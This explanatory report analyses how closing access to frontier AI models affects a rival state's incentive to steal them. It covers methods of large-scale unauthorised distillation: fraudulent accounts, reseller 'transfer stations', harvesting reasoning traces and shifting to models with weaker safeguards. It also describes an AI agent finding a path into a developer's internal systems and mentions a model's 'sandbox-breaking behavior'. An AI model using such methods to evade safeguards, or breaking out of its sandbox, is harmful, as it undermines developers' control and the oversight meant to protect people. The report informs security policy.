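# How closing legitimate access to an AI model changes a rival state's return on stealing it

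## The argument and the ways a model can be obtained

A state that trails in artificial intelligence can get part of the value of a foreign model without espionage. Once a company sells access to the model, the state's agencies and firms can use it, openly or through intermediaries, and its engineers can train their own models on its answers. If the company keeps the model to itself, the state loses both gains and must either build an equal model, which takes time, or steal the original. According to the argument, withholding a model therefore makes it a better target, because theft would now also bring the state the value it could have gotten from the product.

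Closing legitimate access to a model may increase what a rival state gains from a successful theft and still leave the state worse off, because it loses its use of the product and the theft may fail. This became a practical issue in 2026. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that American developers had been restricting access to their most cyber-capable systems for months, and that Alibaba had released its newest flagship model without the files users need to run it themselves.

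### What the developer holds and what the customer buys

Those files hold the model's weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and the weights are the numbers that record those strengths. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough suitable chips can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, calls them "the crown jewels of an AI developer's work".

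Most customers never have access to the weights. They send requests through an application programming interface (API), a connection between their software and the developer's machines. The developer runs the model, returns the answer and charges for it. Because the developer handles every request, it can monitor use, refuse a request or close an account.

A frontier model is one that is among the most capable of its time. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples, and newer models had overtaken all three by the end of that year.

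Making such a model costs far more than running it. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes single training runs approaching $1 billion. Running the model uses its weights, without changing them, to compute one answer at a time. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of input and $40 per million tokens of output for Fable 5.2, which it released in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'*. At that output price, $400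 million would buy ten trillion tokens of output.

The price is only a rough gauge. It includes Anthropic's margin, and models that reason through long intermediate steps use more computing power per answer. The number of chips needed also depends on the use, since a state serving millions of users would need far more than a hacking unit or a research institute. Stealing the weights lets a state skip the expensive work of training the model, which matters most if it is short of chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the United States' AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

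### Four degrees of availability

Developers choose how much of a model to release. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels, from fully closed to fully open, but four are enough for the argument about theft.

The most open choice is to publish the weights, as the Chinese developer Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Anyone can then download and alter the model, and the developer cannot monitor how people use it or recall their copies. A rival state has no reason to steal published weights, though the training data and methods behind them may still be secret.

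The next way is general release, where the public can use the model through an API or an app but the developer keeps the weights private. Fable 5.2 is available this way.

Under restricted release, a developer gives access only to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, for example, shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2 but has different safeguards. When a Fable user asks for help with high-risk cybersecurity work or most biology research, Anthropic blocks the request and serves an answer from an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A developer can therefore use the same weights to offer most abilities to the general public and a few only to vetted organisations. The vetted group can also be fairly broad. Anthropic extended access to the earlier Mythos 5 to about 150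 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, and the companies that now report access to Mythos 5.2 include an email-platform business in Jaipur, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The most restricted case is the withheld model, which the developer has trained but offers to nobody outside the company. In a recent example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale less than two months later.

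Writers on misuse usually draw the important line at publication of the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts its "critical boundary" there because the developer then loses all control over how the model is used. The incentive to steal a model also depends on whether outsiders can obtain its answers. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Astra both have secret weights, but a rival can obtain and learn from the answers of Fable 5.2 only.

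Acharya and Delaney note in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that developers use their most powerful systems internally for months before release, so nearly every released model was withheld for a while. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use a growing number of their most capable systems only inside the company, possibly for the systems' whole working life. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant described a middle course, in which a company never sells its largest model, partly because rivals would train on the outputs, but uses it to train the cheaper models it does sell. The public then gets some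 of the largest model's ability through the cheaper ones.

### Routes open to a state

A state that wants the abilities of a foreign model has several ways to get them besides the slow one of developing them itself. The simplest is sanctioned use, in which its agencies download published weights or open accounts with a provider that accepts them. Not every provider does. Anthropic's regional restrictions bar Chinese laboratories from ordinary accounts, so sanctioned use of Claude is unavailable to them even when Claude is on general sale.

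The remaining route in that case is unauthorised use of the product, through false identities or resellers who pass requests along. The user may simply want the answers or want to train a model on them.

Published research and hiring transfer knowledge of how to build models. Papers are free to read, and people change employers. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, for example, previously worked for OpenAI. This knowledge is valuable. RAND found, in a report on algorithmic insights, that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But anyone who learns a method still needs the chips, data and money for a training run to produce a finished model.

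Intrusion means breaking into the computers of the developer, a supplier or a partner to copy weights or confidential methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* cites Google research from September 2026 that found Chinese state-linked hackers targeting proprietary AI research and models, both at AI laboratories and at organisations that use AI in government, military, healthcare and media work. There is much less evidence of successful theft. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Such thefts may be rare, or victims may fail to notice or report them.

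The last route is through insiders, people with lawful access who copy a file, lend a password or describe a method to a foreign service. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists among its threats insiders who work with foreign governments or criminal organisations to tamper with internal models. Recruiting insiders is one method among several. According to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*, Western officials describe a Chinese effort that includes honey-traps, hacking, investment in strategic businesses and funding for academic research. The routes overlap, since an employee's password can let a hacker in, and hiring becomes theft when a new recruit brings confidential files along.

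### Why unauthorised distillation is a class of its own

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. An engineer sends many prompts to the stronger model through its API and trains the weaker model on the prompts and answers. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts. The technique is common in the industry. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, recalls Elon Musk's courtroom testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill one another's models.

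Much of the dispute over distillation concerns foreign competitors who do it at great scale and against the provider's rules. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three American agencies accused six China-based firms of this. In Washington it is usually called theft, and a bill in Congress is titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

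Sokhansanj thinks distillation should not be called stealing. The distiller never enters the developer's internal systems or sees the weights or source code. It receives only the kind of answers that any account holder could get, which also makes it hard to claim that it has taken a trade secret. Yet he does not regard distillation as ordinary customer use either. It often violates the provider's terms of service, and a distiller who returns under a false name after the provider blocks its account may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A breach of terms alone generally does not violate the Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the offence depends on getting past access restrictions, not on the purpose of the use.

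Unauthorised distillation falls between a purchase and a break-in, and the argument about incentives requires treating it as a separate class. It depends on having a product to query, so it stops when the developer withdraws the product. Intrusion depends only on the model file existing on some machine, which withdrawal does not change. Calling both theft would obscure the fact that withholding a model could end one and encourage the other. This report therefore uses "covert theft" only for intrusion and theft by insiders.

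### The four premises

The argument has four premises and is assembled from parts that published authors defend. All four premises concern how much a rival state would gain by stealing a model. Whether a withheld model is easier or harder to steal is a separate question. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that an internal model is likely no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

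1. **Release leaks value.** A rival with access to the product, and without the weights, captures part of what the model is worth. Nobody disputes this for everyday use. For distillation the amount is in doubt, and Sokhansanj argues that policymakers do not yet know how much it contributes to the strongest Chinese models.

2. **Withholding closes that leak.** This holds only for models that outsiders cannot query at all. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the nearest formal treatment, compares open weights with controlled access, and under his controlled access a state can still distil the hosted model or buy its way in through intermediaries. The conclusion he reaches, that restriction may delay defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, leans partly on those routes staying open.

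3. **The rival values theft against its fallback.** A state compares what it would have after a successful theft with what it could have had anyway. *The Hidden AI Frontier* makes a comparison of this type when it suggests that stealing a finished American model could be far more attractive than building one from scratch. Building from scratch is the right alternative only if the state has nothing better, and for a model on general sale it does. Commey's state puts more effort into acquisition when access is worth more to it. He gives each actor a single level of effort that covers every route together, however, so his model cannot show a state turning from distillation to burglary.

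4. **The gap sets the stakes.** Weights that a rival could match next month are hardly worth an operation, and weights that are years ahead might be worth almost any. On the public evidence the gap is modest: across dozens of tests China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, by the count that 80,000 Hours gives. But those tests compare models that outsiders can use. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, hold that the real danger to American interests lies in theft of the unreleased systems, which are further along than anything on sale. If they are right, the published gap understates what a thief would gain.

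## What a rival can learn from a released model without breaking in

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. Quanta Magazine traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google. At the time, researchers often ran many models together to get better answers. This was cumbersome and expensive, so the Google team wanted to move the combined ability into a single model. Learning algorithms then treated all wrong answers as equally bad. In classic distillation, a small "student" model instead learns from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible answer. For a photograph of a fox, the teacher might give "fox" a high probability, "dog" a low one and "lorry" almost none, which also teaches the student that foxes look more like dogs than lorries.

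A company that distils its own model can read all the probabilities behind each answer. A rival that rents the model usually gets only the text, and in July 2026 Sokhansanj knew of no evidence that distillers were getting the probabilities. The student model therefore learns less from each answer. The text is still useful at several stages of training, and the student gains something different at each.

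### From prompts to a trained student

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the current method of distillation in detail. Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, engineers refine it by giving it good solutions to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and by letting it try hard problems and rewarding successful attempts (reinforcement learning). A distiller can use the teacher model in both phases.

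The distiller first writes prompts or has a model write them. The prompts limit what the student can learn, since the teacher only answers what it is asked. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and agentic reasoning, which means working through tasks with many steps. The distiller can also keep the prompts as exercises for reinforcement learning, and a strong model can write tens of thousands of distinct ones. Developers need such exercises because the supply of good text on the internet is finite.

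Next the distiller sends the prompts and saves the replies. A reply may contain only a finished answer, or it may also include the reasoning that led to it, called a chain of thought. Replies with reasoning are better for training the student model because they show the steps as well as the answer, so many American developers hide the reasoning.

In supervised fine-tuning, the distiller adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to give the teacher's reply to the same prompt. Training lowers the sum of −log p(*y* | *x*) over all the saved pairs, where p(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student answers prompt *x* with the teacher's reply *y*. The student learns how the teacher breaks up a problem, when it uses a tool and how it checks a result. Because the procedure trains the student only to imitate, it doesn't push the student past the teacher on the tasks it copies.

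The teacher can also clean data that the distiller already has. It removes duplicates and junk before pre-training, and it finds subtle reasoning errors in the examples meant for fine-tuning. The student then benefits from the teacher's ability to tell good material from bad, without training on the teacher's own solutions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Z.AI (Zhipu in Chinese) sent Claude more than 3 million requests over ten days in June 2026, mostly to clean material that the company had already distilled.

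Finally, a distiller can use the stronger model to grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A simple program can score a sum, but some tasks need a very capable judge. CNAS's example is converting an entire codebase into another programming language without breaking any of its connected features. The stronger model can be that judge. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude this way, through tasks that asked for grades against a written list of criteria. The student then trains on its own attempts, and all it gets from the teacher is a standard of what counts as good.

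A rival's engineers can also use a released model to help with their own work. Anthropic reported that Alibaba used Claude to develop its reinforcement-learning environments and advance research on model architecture, and that the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. This helps even if none of the model's output enters a training set, so a count of distilled answers would not include it. The help lasts only as long as the engineers can use the product.

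### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic has published two sets of figures. In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. The three had not responded publicly or to media requests when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September Anthropic reported further campaigns, and its list had grown to seven Chinese developers. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company, where it gave a count.

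| Company | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new count |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.AI | none | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

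Anthropic did the counting and attribution itself, and it has a stake in the result because it competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips. But it is the only party that can see the traffic, and it tied some accounts to named researchers or to a company's product plans. The figures leave out campaigns that Anthropic missed and all activity on other providers' models. They may also overstate what went into training. Moonshot, for instance, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as its Kimi model's, and Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some such exchanges for training.

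A rival can begin distilling a new model soon after its release. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while MiniMax was still training the model it was meant for. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller can't switch this quickly to a model that the public cannot use. Anthropic said in September that it had observed no distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. It could have missed some, but the pattern fits the idea that general release exposes a model to distillation.

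Exchanges vary in length, so analysts convert them into tokens. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the entire supervised fine-tuning set of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in early 2025, contained about 6.4 billion. At Fable 5.2's output price, even 400 billion tokens would cost $16 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs to develop.

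CNAS adds that the volume would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude" even after division among the three companies. An equal division gives each company 50 to 130 billion tokens, about one order of magnitude more than R1's set. But the shares were far from equal. If all exchanges were equally long, MiniMax would have taken well over 100 billion tokens and DeepSeek between 1.4 and 3.6 billion, less than R1's set. The February figures therefore support CNAS's claim much better for MiniMax than for all three companies.

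### The September advisory and the Chinese reply

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the companies did this partly through grey-market resellers known as transfer stations, and listed the models that several of them had extracted tokens from. By mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

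The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation.

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of the details are hard to reconcile. Their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period and about seven months after R1. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so later versions may account for some of the entries, but GPT-5 cannot have contributed to the original R1.

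The agencies also wrote that the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than government direction. The state can benefit either way, since Chinese security bodies use the companies' models. According to CNAS, a People's Liberation Army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan worked with a Chinese firm on a system built on DeepSeek. Some state users have received Claude's answers without knowing it. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the army, loaded surveillance footage of a targeted individual into what appeared to be Kimi, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude. Anthropic could then read the request. Users who run a model on their own machines avoid this exposure.

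China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. In the translation published in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusation baseless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that American companies distil Chinese models extensively. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) reported that an embassy spokesperson told Bloomberg the charges were a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

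Moonshot did not immediately answer requests for comment on the advisory, and it declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The most contested claim in the advisory is that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, make it by far the largest model whose developer has offered the weights to the public, as scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. If distillation from Fable explains much of that result, a rival can learn a great deal from a released model.

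Within about a week of K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Users circulated a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of the answers he analysed. This makes it likely that K3's training data included text written by Claude. The evidence doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or how Moonshot got it, because people post Claude's answers all over the internet and other developers train on them too.

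*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers were sceptical of the claims in July. Several pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

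Anthropic's September report, published after the advisory, only partly supports the claim about Fable. It confirms large-scale distillation by Moonshot, but the Claude model it names there is Opus, which received the vast majority of the forwarded requests. It mentions Fable in connection with Z.AI. The agencies may have intelligence from inside Moonshot that Anthropic lacks or did not publish. Even so, Fable's answers could at most have shaped the later stages of K3's training, because pre-training takes weeks or months and Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable 5 in June, about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3.

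K3 was also significantly weaker at cyber operations than other frontier models, according to evaluations by the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government testing bodies. Cyber ability matters more to a security service than what most benchmarks measure.

### What the answers leave out

A rival that distills a model must supply its own pre-trained student model, because it does not get the teacher's weights. It ends up with a better version of that student.

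Distillers also do not normally get a model's hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full non-public reasoning chains. That is now out of date, because Anthropic's September report describes Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI collecting reasoning traces. In one developer's trial of more than twelve thousand requests, however, Claude's defences blocked the vast majority. Claude also now summarises its reasoning before it answers, which makes a captured transcript less useful for training. Developers can therefore reduce how much hidden reasoning leaks, but they cannot withhold answers from paying customers.

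Distillation also gives a rival no access to the teacher model without its safeguards, so the rival can't learn from answers the teacher refuses to give. Z.AI tried to extract cyber skills from Fable before it released GLM-5.3, and Anthropic reports that its safeguards degraded the attempt until Z.AI gave up. Z.AI then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's top model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. So one developer's refusals protect a skill only to the extent that other developers with comparable products also refuse.

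Anthropic has a different worry, which is that a distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards. In its experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic did not say how large the effect was. K3's weak cyber result suggests that the effect has limits at the scale of a real product, though K3 may not be typical.

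Finally, the distiller must supply its own chips to train the student on the data it has collected and to serve the finished model to users. A few days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped registering new users because it lacked computing capacity. Anthropic argues that because of this need for computing power, export controls on chips also limit distillation. CNAS also makes the opposing argument that a distiller saves its own chips for other uses by having American data centres generate the data. Both can be true, because distillation reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability but does not eliminate it. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had obtained Nvidia servers whose sale to China the United States restricts.

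### The dispute over how much distillation contributes

How much companies took does not show how much their models improved as a result. The argument about theft depends on that improvement, because withholding a model removes only the part of a rival's ability that depended on using it.

CNAS argues that distillation helps Chinese AI companies because they put money and engineers into it. They are capable, well-funded firms in one of China's most competitive markets, and CNAS writes that the investment would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it brought them nothing. It adds that Chinese researchers have spoken of a reliance on shortcuts, and that China has no developed industry for selling expert-written training data and reinforcement-learning environments, which suggests that its developers get such material from American models.

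The inference is sound, but it shows only that distillation is worth more to these firms than it costs them. A company will distil whenever that is cheaper than the next best source of data, even if the other source is nearly as good. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes roughly this case. It says that Zyphra distils too, and suggests that Chinese laboratories prefer models to human experts because models are vastly cheaper and give much of the same quality. It also suggests that a Chinese industry of human experts could grow quickly if developers needed one. On this view, a rival that lost access to American models would lose money and some time but keep most of its ability.

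The same essay objects on technical grounds that distilled data mostly serves as "cold-start" material, examples that bring a model to the point where reinforcement learning can begin. The large gains then come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, where the student trains on its own attempts. Another model's solutions fit this stage poorly because they are not what the student would have tried. Lambert applies a similar argument to grading in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He doubts that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning. He writes that graders at that stage are messy, the lift would not be large, and nobody could afford to use Fable that way. Lambert accepts Anthropic's statement that DeepSeek and others use its models in something like this role, but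 he does not think this means the effect is substantial.

CNAS argues that a student model that starts reinforcement learning from a better position solves more problems, so it has more successes to learn from and develops more advanced strategies. The improved model then produces better data for the next one. If that is right, even a slightly weaker start can grow into a large difference. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a weak start permanently limits what reinforcement learning can reach or only delays progress. If it only delays progress, distillation saves a rival time, and withholding the model removes that saving.

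Sokhansanj bases his doubts on the February disclosure, in which DeepSeek had made only 150,000 exchanges, far fewer than Moonshot or MiniMax, although its models were among the strongest in China. He took this as a sign that DeepSeek's distillation might be close to what every AI company does. The September figures weaken the example considerably. In July 2026 DeepSeek was sending Claude an average of over 860,000 requests a day, more than five times the total disclosed in February. The February figure also covered only Claude, while the agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok as well. But the newer traffic cannot explain the strength of models that DeepSeek had already released, and Sokhansanj's broader point still stands that the volume of distillation has no obvious relationship to the quality of the resulting model.

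A few small tests have measured the effect of distillation directly. According to CNAS, Epoch AI tested publicly available distilled models and found that the technique meaningfully improved their scores on specific benchmarks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites a 2024 project by Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. The researchers collected eight answers to each question from an OpenAI model, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and reported that the model trained on them had improved greatly. Anthropic says its own tests produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, and Jacob Klein, its head of threat research, has said the company saw improvements from distilling its own models. These results are evidence that distillation has some effect, but they do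 not show that it could bring a laboratory that is well behind the frontier up to it.

People also disagree about whether a distilled model can equal its teacher. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 held that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer consistently held, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". That would follow if they only distilled, but a developer that distils first and then runs its own reinforcement learning is not limited to the teacher's performance.

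On this evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese developers a good deal of money and some months of work, mostly in coding and reasoning. The agencies' word "core" is stronger than a count of requests can support.

### Why nobody has measured it

A clean test of how much distillation contributes to a Chinese developer's model would involve training the model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. According to CNAS, this would require the developer's baseline model, its private training data, and the distilled exchanges, which are scattered across several American providers. Outside analysts have none of these. Even if they did, CNAS adds, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and Epoch AI projects that such runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

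The answer might also change soon. Distillers began by collecting models' reasoning and have since added synthetic data, data cleaning and grading. The value of a strong grader probably depends heavily on whether the problems take 10,000 tokens to solve or 10 million.

Comparing finished models does not show whether Chinese companies relied on distillation. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of coding and scientific reasoning than on abstract puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmark. Distillation would produce that pattern if coding and scientific skills were easier to extract, but so would a decision by Chinese companies to devote scarce computing power to the skills customers pay for.

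Researchers could run smaller experiments, distilling one open model into another at several sizes, with and without each of the uses described above, to see where the gains come from and whether they persist after reinforcement learning. CNAS recommends controlled studies of this kind but holds that governments already have enough evidence to act. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to investigate, including whether open-weight models already provide the same uplift, before Congress adopts stronger measures.

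## What remains to a rival when a model is withheld

If distillation saves a rival some months and a good deal of money, withholding the model removes that saving. The argument about incentives assumes that the rival can then reach the model only through a break-in or an insider. That is true of the weights but less so of the model's answers. In 2026 developers gave partners and contractors access to even closely guarded models, and outsiders reportedly got into one that way on the day it was announced. A rival can also wait for the developer to release the model, or for a competitor to sell one as good.

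### What a thief gets with the weights

A state that runs stolen weights on its own machines is free of the provider's supervision. Its officers can give the model secret documents without showing them to a foreign company, its engineers can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and nobody abroad can switch it off.

The copy is also a better teacher than a rented model, because its holder gets the probabilities, the full chain of thought and the answers that the developer's safeguards would have blocked. Covino and Delaney expect Chinese developers to exploit this through a "take and transfer" approach, in which a company distils the stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did with its own R1, and then undercuts American prices. They think this would let Chinese developers bypass American chip controls, but it would do so only in part, because a thief has to generate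 the training examples on its own chips rather than in American data centres.

The number of chips a thief needs depends on how it plans to use the model. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. Sixteen chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold one copy and some of the data it is processing, so two eight-chip servers could run it for a small team. American developers keep the sizes of their best models secret, but a model several times larger would still need only dozens of chips.

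The security uses that Covino and Delaney fear are possible at this scale. They suggest that Chinese hackers could use a stolen model to find unknown flaws in software, write malware that evades detection and strengthen their operations against American infrastructure. Research on AI itself needs far more chips. AI Frontiers argues that if China stole a system capable of automating that research, its energy supply and willingness to build at scale could tip the global balance of technological power in its favour. But energy and construction can't replace the chips that China would need to run each copy of the model and the experiments the copies propose. 80,000 Hours estimates that China has about a sixteenth of America's AI computing power, so it would probably get less research out of the stolen model than the American owner does.

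Stolen weights do not include the training data or the methods that produced them. A thief can train the copy further but cannot repeat the original run or build the next generation from it as its developer would. This matters less if the model is good at AI research, because it could help its new owners work out the missing methods. Some internal models may also contain part of the know-how. AI Frontiers mentions Gemini for Google, an internal coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data.

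A stolen copy also becomes outdated. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and, as The Geek reported in *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about eleven weeks later. MiniMax, which was renting Claude under false pretences, could move to a new version within a day, but a thief would have to break in again or stay inside the developer's network undetected to get one.

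Not every intrusion reaches the weights. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that researchers at Cathedral, an outside group, used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than twelve hours. Anthropic said the researchers saw business data but no weights or source code.

### Why unreleased models might be the main prize

The AI Frontiers essay argues that a rival that waits for a model's release before stealing the weights stays behind, because months pass between training and release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and the public would not get that model for months. To reach the frontier, a rival has to steal a model "hot off the GPU racks". The essay adds that companies have a growing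 reason to keep their best research tools to themselves, since competitors could use them to catch up.

Covino and Delaney count both future products and specialised research models among the likely targets. Stealing a future product mostly gains the thief time. The thief can use the model for months before its release, and afterwards holds a private copy of something that others can rent. Stealing a research model that the developer never means to sell gains a rival much more, because it could not get access to that model by waiting.

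Both pieces argue for more government help with security, and neither gives an example of a state stealing an unreleased model. The timing argument compares stealing early with stealing late, but a rival that can rent the finished product and train on its answers has little need to steal late. It is choosing between stealing now and using the product in a few months, so theft gains it a head start and whatever the weights provide that an account does not.

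### Whether limited release would end distillation

In mid-2026, after the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's best models, many observers predicted that delayed or limited releases would soon end Chinese distillation. Kevin Xu responded "Not really" when he reported this prediction on his blog Interconnected.

Xu had recently visited most of China's leading laboratories, including the three that Anthropic accused in February. He came away thinking, much as CNAS does, that they distil mainly because China lacks good suppliers of training data such as Mercor, an American company that pays engineers and consultants to write and grade it. One Chinese team said that the local vendors it had tried delivered poor work. Independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax suffer most, because laboratories inside large technology companies can use the parent's data, such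 as ByteDance's video. Xu therefore expected the loss of distillation to be a temporary setback for the independents and to matter less to the others. Like the Zyphra essay, he predicted that Chinese suppliers would appear once there was demand, because the business is easy to enter.

Xu put Alibaba among the companies that need distillation less, but it was by far the heaviest user on the list in Anthropic's September figures. Alibaba evidently still found Claude's answers worth collecting despite having plenty of its own data, though Xu could be right that losing access to Claude would not set it back for long.

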